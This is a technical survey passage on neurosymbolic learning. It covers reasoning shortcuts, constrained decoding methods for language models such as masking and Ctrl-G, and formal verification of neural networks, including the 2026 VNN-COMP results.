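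Marconato and colleagues describe how to count such shortcuts. They assume that each image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the label. A deterministic shortcut is then a map from true to predicted concepts that gets some concepts wrong but leaves the label unchanged for every combination in the training data. If a network can learn any map, and M combinations share a label, each can map to any of the M, which gives Mᴹ possibilities for that label. For XOR, two combinations share each label, so 2² × 2² = 16 maps fit the data, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts. If the network has to read each digit separately, the only shortcut left is swapping 0 and 1.

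The addition task shows that shortcuts can be impossible. Let r(a) be the reading of digit a by a network that sees one image at a time. If the training data include every digit added to itself and the network gets these sums right, then r(a) + r(a) = a + a, so r(a) = a and no shortcut exists. A network that reads both images together has many more possible readings. Ten pairs of digits sum to 9, and the network could read each pair as any of the ten, which allows 10¹⁰ mappings for this sum alone. Shortcuts are also possible when the training data include too few sums. If the only sums are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network can read 4, 5, 3 and 2 as 3, 6, 1 and 4.

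A network could also mix several shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues cite a theorem that covers this case for methods such as DeepProbLog, in which splitting probability between concepts with different labels never makes a label more certain. If no deterministic shortcut exists, every network that fits the labels as well as possible has learned the right concepts. The theorem assumes unlimited data and training that finds the optimum, so an actual training run may still fail to learn them.

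One of DeepProbLog's tests shows this failure clearly. The program received three images and only the information that the third digit was the sum of the first two. The network soon classified every digit as 0, which satisfies the rule because 0 + 0 = 0. Similarly, *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) notes that a network can satisfy a rule of the form "P implies Q" by always predicting that P is false, without learning Q.

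According to Marconato and colleagues, shortcuts occur in many benchmarks, but it is hard to tell how common they are in real applications. They matter when somebody reuses or relies on the concepts, though they may not matter to someone who only wants correct labels on familiar data. In one driving benchmark, a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, so a network that confuses the two still stops whenever it should. But if an ambulance uses the same network with a new rule that allows it to cross red lights in an emergency, it may drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. Likewise, a proof that the car always stops when the network detects a pedestrian would give little assurance that it stops for real pedestrians.

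### Removing shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to label some concepts. A few labelled digits would rule out the swap in the XOR task. But in many applications such labels are expensive, which is why developers train on the final answers.

A second task with the same concepts can sometimes replace these labels. Suppose the network must also predict whether both digits are 1. Swapping 0 and 1 now fails because it turns two zeros into two ones, so a network that reads the digits separately has no shortcut left. A network that reads them together still has three, since it can misread "0 and 1" as "1 and 0", make the reverse mistake, or do both.

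Other remedies change the training objective. To stop a network from reading every digit as 0, the longer DeepProbLog paper penalizes the network unless it predicts many different digits across a batch of images. The network still collapsed when this penalty had a weight of 2, and with a weight of 4 it sometimes learned the right digits and sometimes wrong ones. Such a penalty cannot prevent the XOR swap, because the predictions of a network that swaps 0 and 1 are just as varied as those of a correct one. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) cites a proof that abductive learning reduces the risk of shortcuts, given a suitable measure of closeness between readings.

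*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes a network that recognises concepts by comparing the input with prototypes, or typical representations, of each concept. This design greatly reduces the number of deterministic shortcuts if inputs with the same concept form clusters inside the network, which may not happen for concepts that look alike. The paper reports significantly better concepts on two artificial tasks and on the driving benchmark, with very few labels. Marconato and colleagues still consider preventing shortcuts without a large labelling effort an open problem.

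### The dispute over independent outputs

Both the semantic loss and DeepProbLog usually treat the network's outputs as independent given the input. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes networks overconfident and hard to train. For example, if exactly one of two labels must be true, independent outputs satisfy the rule with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂, which equals 1 only when one output is 1 and the other is 0. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 would represent the two options as equally likely, but they break the rule half the time, so the loss pushes the network towards one option even if the input gives no reason to prefer it. The loss's two minima are also isolated points, and van Krieken and colleagues prove that the minima of such losses are usually disconnected.

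*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), by Faronius and Dos Martires, replies that these conclusions depend on a non-standard version of the semantic loss that leaves out negative examples, and so do not directly apply to standard systems. Their experiments suggest that independence even helps. When the training data only narrow the correct answer down to several candidates, a learner tends to put all its probability on whichever candidate was most probable at the start. Independent outputs avoided this effect.

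Later that year, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* that a model with independent outputs cannot represent uncertainty over certain combinations of concepts. In the XOR task, a network that swaps 0 and 1 fits the labels as well as one that reads the digits correctly. Given an image of 1 and 0, a well-calibrated network would therefore give probability 0.5 to "1 and 0" and 0.5 to "0 and 1". But if the network's outputs are independent, giving each digit a 0.5 probability of being 1 also gives a total probability of 0.5 to "0 and 0" and "1 and 1", which contradict the label. Such a network can fit the labels only by settling on one reading, so its confidence in that reading is not evidence that the reading is right.

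The two sides partly address different questions. The reply mainly concerns whether independence makes learning harder, on which the evidence is mixed. The later proof concerns which distributions a model can represent, which no loss function or training data can change. Independence may be harmless for someone who only needs accurate labels, but it limits anyone who wants the model to indicate which of its concepts are unreliable. A mixture of two independent distributions, one for each reading, is enough to express the uncertainty in the XOR task. Semantic probabilistic layers already allow such mixtures, and Marconato and colleagues also discuss ensembles of networks and diffusion models for this purpose.

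## Making a language model's output satisfy a constraint

Developers often need a language model's whole output to meet a formal constraint, such as parsing as JSON so that another program can read it, or containing certain keywords. Asking for this in the prompt often fails. A semantic probabilistic layer solves a similar problem for a fixed set of labels by multiplying two compatible circuits, but this does not work for a Transformer, which is not such a circuit.

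### Masking and conditioning

The most common form of constrained decoding is masking. Before the model generates each token, a program finds the tokens that can still lead to a valid text, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls this greedy, because masking enforces the constraint one token at a time.

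Masking does not account for how likely a valid ending is. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model writes five binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The constraint allows 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. These 17 strings are equally probable under the model, so each should have probability 1/17 given the constraint. But masking allows both digits at the first step, so the model starts with 0 half of the time. The mask then forces four more zeros, which gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

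The same effect can produce nonsense in ordinary text. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, used a masking tool called guidance to generate a sentence ending with "in the park". The tool allows almost any word before that phrase, since the phrase can always follow later. The output ended with "an heavily secured.in the park".

Masking can even produce output that violates the constraint. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model writing JSON can keep opening braces until it reaches the length limit, because each brace is valid as long as closing braces could follow. In the paper's test on function calls of up to 128 tokens, about 5% of masked JSON outputs broke the constraint. A stricter mask, which allows a token only if the text can still be finished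 within the limit, removed all these failures. It slowed generation by 10%, compared with 8% for ordinary masking. However, it doesn't correct the probabilities. In the earlier example, it would still produce 00000 half of the time, because all the valid strings have the same length.

The correct probabilities follow from the product rule:

p(next token | text, constraint) ∝ p(next token | text) · p(constraint will hold | text, next token).

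Masking replaces the last factor with 1 whenever it is above zero. In the example with five digits, the exact factor is 1/16 after an initial 0 and 1 after an initial 1, which gives the correct split of 1/17 to 16/17. Computing this factor exactly for a Transformer is as hard as summing out missing tokens. With 20 tokens left and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations. Generating complete texts and discarding the invalid ones samples from exactly the right distribution, but if only one text in a million is valid, finding one takes a million attempts on average.

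### How Ctrl-G estimates the missing factor

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a probabilistic circuit, so it can sum over continuations efficiently. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GeLaTo, which makes a language model's output include certain keywords by using an HMM to estimate the probability that the rest of the text will satisfy this constraint. Ctrl-G (2024) extends the method to any constraint that a deterministic finite automaton can check.

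The first step is to train an HMM by maximum likelihood on texts sampled from the language model. This training does not use the constraint, so the same HMM works for every constraint.

Next, the user writes the constraint as an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads one token at a time. Its current state and the token determine its next state, and it accepts a text if it ends in an accepting state. Three states are enough for the constraint that "gets cold" must appear. The automaton starts in A and moves to B when it reads "gets". From B, it moves to C on "cold", stays in B on another "gets", and returns to A on any other token. C is the accepting state, and the automaton never leaves it. Standard algorithms can combine such automata with "and", "or" and "not".

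The third step computes V_r(z, s), the probability that the automaton will accept if r tokens remain, the HMM is in state z and the automaton is in state s. With no tokens left, this is 1 if s is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. For larger r,

V_r(z, s) = Σ_z′ p(z′ | z) · Σ_x p(x | z′) · V_{r−1}(z′, s′),

where s′ is the automaton's state after it reads token x in state s. The program fills in this table once, before generation starts. The total extra work for n tokens is proportional to n × m × h², where m is the number of transitions between automaton states and h the number of HMM states.

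During generation, for each candidate token, the program averages V over the possible HMM states and multiplies the result by the language model's probability for that token. It then rescales the products so that they sum to 1.

Suppose a model has written "The wind", has three tokens left, and must use the word "cold". The automaton needs two states, "not yet used" and "used". The HMM also has two states: T, for text about temperature, which emits "cold" half the time, and O, for other text, which never emits it. The HMM stays in T with probability 0.8 and moves from O to T with probability 0.1.

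If one token is left and "cold" has not appeared, the probability of success is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 from T and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 from O. If two tokens are left, it is

- from T: 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.57
- from O: 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.115

Suppose the language model gives "howled" a probability of 0.7 and "felt" 0.3, and the HMM is in state O after "howled" and in state T after "felt". The products are 0.7 × 0.115 = 0.081 and 0.3 × 0.57 = 0.171, and normalizing them gives "felt" a probability of 0.68. Masking would leave it at 0.3, because "cold" can still follow either word.

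If the program samples "felt", the next step might look like this:

| Next token | Language model | Factor from the HMM | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| cold | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| like | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.04 |

If it then samples "very", every last token except "cold" has a factor of zero, and the result is "The wind felt very cold".

### What the guarantee covers

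Ctrl-G's output always satisfies the automaton, however poor the HMM is. If no valid text can follow a token, the sum over valid continuations is empty and the factor is exactly zero.

Guiding a language model with a hidden Markov model (HMM) only approximates the language model's distribution conditioned on the constraint. The accuracy depends on how well the HMM predicts the language model's chance of meeting the constraint, and HMMs are much weaker models of text than Transformers. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports that an HMM trained to imitate GPT2-large failed to capture how continuations depend on the preceding text. A bad estimate can steer the language model towards awkward wording, and there is no known bound on the approximation error.

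Sequential Monte Carlo can reduce the error. It extends several partial texts in parallel and repeatedly replaces low-weight texts with copies of high-weight ones. The weights correct for the difference between the guided probabilities and the correct ones, and the result approaches the correct distribution as the number of texts grows. Dang and colleagues combined this method with HMM guidance to write SQL database queries. With a single text, which resampling cannot correct, 56.2% of the guided queries returned the right result, compared with 59.8% for masking. With eight texts, guidance reached 69.1% and masking 67.2%. An HMM's estimates can therefore slightly lower accuracy when they are not corrected. Computing them also made generation 3 to 10 times slower in the function-call test, depending on the size of the HMM.

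### The 2024 experiments

Zhang, Kung and colleagues tested Ctrl-G mainly on editing stories. They used TULU2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and trained an HMM with 32,768 states and about 2 billion parameters on 5 million texts sampled from TULU2. The task was to continue a story or fill a gap in one, usually with one to three required phrases, a required length, or both. Annotators who did not know the constraints rated the text's quality from 1 to 5. The table gives averages over the settings.

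| Task | Method | Quality | Constraint met | Met, with quality above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | TULU2, prompt only | 3.83 | 23% | 21% |
| Continuation | GPT-4, prompt only | 4.40 | 57% | 56% |
| Continuation | TULU2 with Ctrl-G | 4.08 | 100% | 92% |
| Insertion | TULU2, prompt only | 2.71 | 12% | 6% |
| Insertion | GPT-4, prompt only | 3.44 | 36% | 24% |
| Insertion | TULU2 with Ctrl-G | 3.67 | 100% | 79% |

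Ctrl-G satisfies the constraints 100% of the time by construction, so the quality ratings are more informative. GPT-4's continuations were rated higher, as expected of a much larger model. On insertion, Ctrl-G scored slightly higher on average, and even with no required phrase or length it nearly equalled GPT-4 (3.77 against 3.79). Ctrl-G treats the text after the gap as part of the constraint, so the HMM steers the model towards words that lead into that text.

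The comparison of success rates is less fair to GPT-4. For every method, the researchers drew 128 samples and kept the most probable one. If they had first used a simple program to discard GPT-4's samples that lacked the required phrases or length, its success rate would probably have been much higher.

### Constraints that need large automata

A deterministic automaton can be far too large even for a constraint that is easy to state. Suppose the 20th token from the end must be a keyword. The output could end at any token, so the automaton's states have to record which of the last 20 tokens were keywords, and that takes about a million states. A nondeterministic automaton may follow several routes at once and accepts if any of them succeeds. It can start a new route at each keyword and count 20 tokens from there, so it needs only about 20 states.

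Several routes through the automaton may accept the same text, so a simple sum would count that text several times. Counting each text once is #P-complete. Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, estimate the sum by sampling continuations and counting each one only along a single designated route. They prove that the estimate from their method, NFA-LM, is within a chosen percentage of the HMM's exact value with high probability. The bound does not cover the difference between the HMM and the language model.

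They tested it on 500 constraints that are hard for deterministic automata, with a limit of 256 seconds each. These are the results for Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model:

| Method | Constraint met | Average time | Quality (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 45.4% | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
| XGrammar (masking) | 100% | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | 43.4% | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM | 100% | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

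The quality scores cover only outputs that met the constraint, so the first and third rows may describe easier cases. XGrammar and NFA-LM both met the constraint in all 500 cases, so their scores are comparable. In one case, a keyword had to appear on both sides of "and". XGrammar produced a good sentence followed by 46 repetitions of "end" before the missing words, while NFA-LM produced a single natural sentence. The judge was a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Without any decoding method, it met only 61.2% of the constraints, so such methods are still needed with newer models, at least for constraints this unusual.

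### From automata to grammars

Programming languages and many data formats allow brackets inside brackets to any depth. No finite automaton can track unlimited nesting, but a context-free grammar can describe it with rules that refer to themselves. Computing the HMM's probability that a text will follow such a grammar is #P-hard in general. The computation takes polynomial time if every valid text has only one derivation from the rules, but repeating it for each token makes the total time cubic in the length of the text.

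In *Tractable Constrained Generation with LL(1) Grammars*, Maene and Van den Broeck (2026) make this linear with Ctrl-CFG, a method for LL(1) grammars, in which the next symbol always determines which rule to use. Ctrl-CFG computes the HMM's probability that the text will remain valid through the next k tokens. This is an upper bound on the factor that Ctrl-G would use, because the text can still fail later.

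The five-digit example shows the effect of k. After an initial 0, the next k digits are all zeros with probability 1/2ᵏ, and after an initial 1 any digits are valid. The probability of 00000 is therefore 1/(2ᵏ + 1). With k = 0 this is 1/2, the same as masking. It falls to 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9 as k increases, and reaches the correct value of 1/17 at k = 4. In a longer text, a problem more than k tokens ahead would not affect the choice.

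Maene and Van den Broeck tested Ctrl-CFG on generating molecules in SMILES, a string notation. The grammar does not capture all of chemistry, so they checked the molecules with separate software. At the same level of diversity, Ctrl-CFG produced more valid molecules than masking and nearly matched the results of discarding invalid samples, which is exact but slower. With k = 4, it matched the validity and diversity of a model with about twice as many parameters and ran 8.3% faster. The evaluation covers only one benchmark with three classes of molecules, so it is unclear how well a short look-ahead works for long programs.

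### The tools in current use

Most developers still use masking. XGrammar and Outlines are popular open-source tools that plug into software for running language models, and commercial services such as OpenAI's interface offer constrained output too. As far as Dang and colleagues know, all of these tools and services only mask tokens. Developers use masking mainly because it is fast. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports throughput close to unconstrained generation, after some preprocessing for each grammar and vocabulary.

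Masking is also accurate enough when all the allowed tokens are about equally likely to lead to valid text, because the missing factor then cancels out. This is probably common when a capable model fills in a simple form. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) finds that constraints help a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter one, as long as the constraint matches the code the user wants.

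Özgü and colleagues propose SHIM, a correction that needs less computation. The masking tool already tracks its position in the grammar, and SHIM uses a small model, such as a logistic regression, to predict the missing factor from that position and the candidate token. Training this model takes 1,000 outputs of the language model and at most five minutes. The logistic regression came closer than masking to the correct distribution on 12 of 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers, and took slightly less time per output. On SQL it did so for three of four queries. Unlike Ctrl-G's HMM, SHIM must be retrained for each grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model itself by reinforcement learning while the mask is active.

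### Wishes that no automaton or grammar can express

Every precise constraint on texts of limited length can be expressed as an automaton, because there are only finitely many such texts, but the automaton may be too large to build. For instance, if a text must repeat an arbitrary earlier passage word for word, the automaton needs a different state for each possible passage. A context-free grammar does not avoid this problem either.

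Other desired properties have no precise definition. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) gives style, safety and persona as examples, since they depend on the meaning of the whole text. TRACE uses an HMM to estimate how likely the finished text is to have such a property, which can steer the model but guarantees nothing. Developers can also enforce a precisely defined substitute, such as using an automaton to ban a list of offensive words, though a text can be offensive without them. Zhang, Kung and colleagues used mentioning every given number as a substitute for careful reasoning. On 293 school mathematics problems in which TULU2 had failed to use all the given numbers, forcing it to mention them raised its accuracy from 24.9% to 28.3%.

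Outputs that all satisfy a strict format can still often be wrong. In the function-call test by Dang and colleagues, every output generated with HMM guidance was valid JSON of the required form, but at most 71.6% called the right function with the right arguments.

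## Proving properties of neural networks

A neural network verifier tries to prove that a network's outputs already meet a requirement, whereas constrained decoding changes a model's output to meet one. The user gives the verifier a network, a region of inputs and a description of a forbidden output. The verifier then either proves that no input in the region produces a forbidden output or returns a counterexample, an input that does.

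Suppose the admissions network takes a grade average G between 0 and 1, and we claim that it admits every first-time applicant who passed the exam and has an average of at least 0.6, even without work experience. The region is E = 1, F = 1, W = 0 and 0.6 ≤ G ≤ 1, and the forbidden output is a score s of 0 or less. For these applicants, the hidden unit's total is 1 − G and s is G − 0.5, as before. So s is at least 0.1, which proves the claim for infinitely many applicants. If we lower the minimum average to 0.4, the claim is false, and G = 0.4 is a counterexample with s = −0.1.

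### Which properties people verify

Most research concerns local robustness, meaning that the prediction stays the same for all inputs within a stated distance of a given input. For an image x₀ and a distance ε, these inputs are usually all images x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for each colour value i. With ε = 2/255, each value can change by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people hardly notice. An output is forbidden if another class scores at least as high as the original one.

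Other properties cover much larger regions. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs that describe the two aircraft, 300 hidden units in six layers, and five outputs that score the possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One property is that "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Because each input is a physical quantity, such as a distance or a speed, engineers can state this property precisely.

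Monotonicity properties compare two inputs, as in the claim that better grades never lead to a worse outcome. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that estimate how many database records match a query, where a larger input should produce a larger estimate. To check this, the verifier has to reason about two copies of the network at once.

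A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property, and complete if it decides every instance given enough time. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. But verifiers usually give no evidence when they report that a violation is impossible, as Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

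A complete verifier for ReLU networks can also solve SAT. In the admissions network, the unit h = max(0, F − W − G) equals 1 when the clause (¬F ∨ W ∨ G) is false and 0 when it is true. We can build such a unit for every clause of a formula. For inputs of 0 and 1, the formula is then true exactly when these units add up to 0.

The region also contains fractions, which we have to rule out. If every variable is 0.5, the unit for any clause with three literals is 0, even if the formula is unsatisfiable. For each variable x, we therefore add the term max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input is a satisfying assignment if the clause units and these terms add up to 0. One of the competition's benchmarks turns 100 random formulas into networks in a similar way. These networks have only one hidden layer, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks.

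Deciding whether a counterexample exists is also in NP, because the network becomes linear once a case is chosen for every unit. But an ACAS Xu network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of cases.

Most combinations never occur within a given region. In the first admissions claim, the unit's total was never negative, so there was only one case. Such a unit is called stable, and a unit whose total can have either sign is called unstable. Enlarging the region usually makes more units unstable, so the same network can be easy to verify for small changes to an image and very hard for larger ones.

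### Splitting cases only when necessary

Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced the SMT solver Reluplex in 2017 and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks. Reluplex uses separate variables for a unit's total z and its output y, and first solves only the linear constraints. The solution may contain values that no ReLU can produce, such as z = −1 and y = 0.3. Reluplex then repairs the pair, for example by setting y to 0, and adjusts the other variables to match. It splits a unit into two cases only after several repairs of that unit have failed. This lazy approach can often finish without splitting most of the units. Its successor, Marabou, extends the method.

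NeuralSAT, a more recent verifier, adds the clause learning used in SAT solvers. To do so, it represents whether a unit is active (has a positive total) as a Boolean variable.

Mixed-integer programming puts the cases directly into an optimisation problem. Suppose we know that z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. A variable a that must be 0 or 1 then describes the unit exactly:

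y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ z − l · (1 − a).

The inequalities force y = z when a is 1, and y = 0 and z ≤ 0 when a is 0. The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear and gives a bound on the true optimum. It then fixes a to 0 or 1 for one unit after another until it can decide whether the property holds. The first bound is much tighter when l and u are close to the true limits of z, so a fast way to compute tight bounds on z helps this method too.

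### Bounding the output without splitting

Bound propagation starts with a region of inputs and computes, for each layer in turn, a set guaranteed to contain every value the layer can produce from those inputs. If the final set, which may also include outputs the network cannot produce, contains no forbidden output, the property holds.

Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden units that both compute max(0, x). The output is the first unit minus the second, and we want to prove that it is at most 0.4. The output is always 0, so the claim is true.

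Interval bound propagation keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each value. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so the output lies between −1 and 1. The upper bound of 1 is too high to prove the claim, because the intervals do not capture that the two units are always equal.

Linear bound propagation keeps this connection in part by bounding each unit with straight lines in x. The line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1) is never below the ReLU, so max(0, x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. For the lower bound, any line αx with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do. We use the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second, since we subtract the second:

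output ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx = 0.5 + (0.5 − α)x.

The right-hand side is largest at one end of the interval, where it equals max(α, 1 − α). A slope of 0 or 1 gives a bound of 1, no better than intervals. The best slope is 0.5, which gives a bound of 0.5. A large network has many such slopes, and a method called α-CROWN adjusts them by gradient ascent until the bounds stop improving.

Another common representation is the zonotope, which expresses each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared variables that each range from −1 to 1 (*Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, 2021). Here the two units become 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₁ and 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are new variables for the approximation error of each unit. Subtracting one from the other cancels the terms in x and leaves 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂, which is again at most 0.5. According to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying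 Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), a zonotope represents a ReLU exactly if the ReLU's input keeps one sign and must approximate it otherwise.

An upper bound of 0.5 neither proves nor refutes the claim that the output is at most 0.4. Bound propagation on its own is therefore sound but incomplete.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits the problem when the bounds are too loose and computes new bounds for each part. In the example, we split at x = 0. Both units are exactly 0 if x is negative and exactly x if x is positive. The upper bound is 0 in each half, which proves the claim.

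Splitting the inputs works well for networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu. Networks that process images have thousands, so verifiers usually split unstable units instead. One branch contains the inputs that give the unit a total z of at least 0, and the other contains the rest. For a unit deep in the network, these sets can have complicated shapes. β-CROWN avoids describing them by adding a term β · z, with β ≥ 0, to the upper bound in the first branch. This term is never negative for inputs in this branch, so the bound remains valid for them, and a good choice of β can make it much tighter. In the second branch, the term is −β · z.

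Splitting every unstable unit leaves only linear problems, so the method is complete for ReLU networks. It can take exponential time, but a split often tightens the bounds on many other units, so one calculation may settle many combinations. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines optimised slopes with these splits and processes many branches in parallel on a graphics processor.

Whether this works depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. A tool called Relusplitter makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it so that stable units become unstable while every output stays the same. Memory is another limit. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) report that standard versions of bound propagation must hold all their matrices on a single processor, and they adapt two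 methods from large-scale training to spread the matrices over several.

### The 2026 competition

The verification competition VNN-COMP has compared such tools every year since 2020. In 2026 its regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, for a maximum total of 2,400.

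The table shows the first four tools, along with a deliberately simple one that came ninth.

| Verifier | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN had also won the year before, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. Vibecheck was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. It mostly combines published methods, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and optimised slopes, with a fast branch-and-bound solver that may be partly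 new.

SuperSimple searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradients and then tries bound propagation, but it never splits the problem. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. This suggests that gradient search finds most of the violations in these benchmarks, and that splitting matters mainly for proofs. However, SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and on only 17 benchmarks, which accounts for some of the difference.

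The winner solved 94% of the instances, but it may not solve 94% of the problems that arise in practice, because the people who propose a benchmark choose its networks, regions and time limits. The α,β-CROWN team proposed several of the benchmarks. A network's parameter count is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change.

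Verifiers have still clearly improved on fixed problems. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per instance.

### Training networks to be easier to verify

An ordinary image classifier usually has so many counterexamples close to its training images that there is little robustness to prove. Certified training makes a network more robust and easier to verify. The basic version computes interval bounds on the class scores for the whole region around each training image. It then calculates the loss for the worst case, where the correct class has the lowest score within its bounds and every other class has the highest. If this loss becomes small, the intervals alone prove robustness for that image.

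Interval training also penalises networks for the looseness of the bounds. The network with two identical units always outputs 0, but the method would treat its output as uncertain and shrink the weights. In a classifier, this can remove useful computations along with unsafe ones. Newer methods such as MTL-IBP therefore combine the interval loss with the loss on a bad input that an attack has found.

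Ladner and colleagues report results for six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, two collections of small photographs. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy counts only the correctly classified images whose classification is proven to stay the same throughout the region. α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network.

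| Data and distance | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

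Training for robustness at a larger distance greatly reduces accuracy. Standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from about 84% at 2/255 to 57% at 8/255, while good classifiers trained without a robustness requirement exceed 95%. Those classifiers are usually larger and have different architectures, so certified training is not the only reason for the gap.

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, which leaves open which of the two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 is more robust. The wide network has a certified accuracy of 60.28%, but its true robust accuracy would be 74.61% if it were robust on every image whose query timed out. The corresponding range for the narrower network is 66.04% to 72.62%. The wide network may therefore be more robust but harder to verify. Far fewer queries timed out at 8/255, probably because training at this distance pushes the networks harder towards functions that simple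 bounds can handle.

Even a high certified accuracy covers only small changes to individual colour values. It does not cover rotating the image or moving the camera, which can alter many values by large amounts. One remedy is to place a generative network in front of the classifier. The combined network takes as input a few numbers that control, for example, how far an image is sheared, and the region is a range of these numbers. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may differ from what a real camera would record.

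### Vision transformers

Transformers are harder to bound than the networks above because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. For each token, an attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors from other tokens, with weights from a softmax. Suppose two weights each lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and both values they multiply are exactly 1. The weights sum to 1, so the true average is 1, but bounding them separately gives a range from 0.6 to 1.4. Linear bounds can reduce such errors but not remove them, and the errors grow from layer to layer.

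Networks still have to be small to be verified, as the competition's vision transformers show. One has two layers and the other three, with three attention heads in each layer and fewer than 80,000 parameters in total. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed the benchmark, deliberately made the networks shallow and narrow and replaced layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers, with batch normalisation. The properties cover changes of at most 1/255 to each colour value.

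### Language models

Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change in colour. Researchers usually replace words with synonyms or paraphrase the sentence, convert the results to embeddings (the vectors that represent text inside a network), and verify the network over a region that contains them all. *NLP Verification* (2024) compares several shapes for this region. It finds that boxes are easy to compute but include the most unwanted points, whereas convex hulls, the tightest convex regions around the embeddings, are precise but take too much computation. Zonotopes are a compromise, but the best complete verifiers do not support them as input regions.

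The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, uses a language model to turn sentences into vectors and a small network with 128 hidden units to classify them. One version recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and another concerns medical questions. The verifier checks only the small network, so a proof covers every vector in the box around the known paraphrases, but the language model may map a new paraphrase to a vector outside that box.

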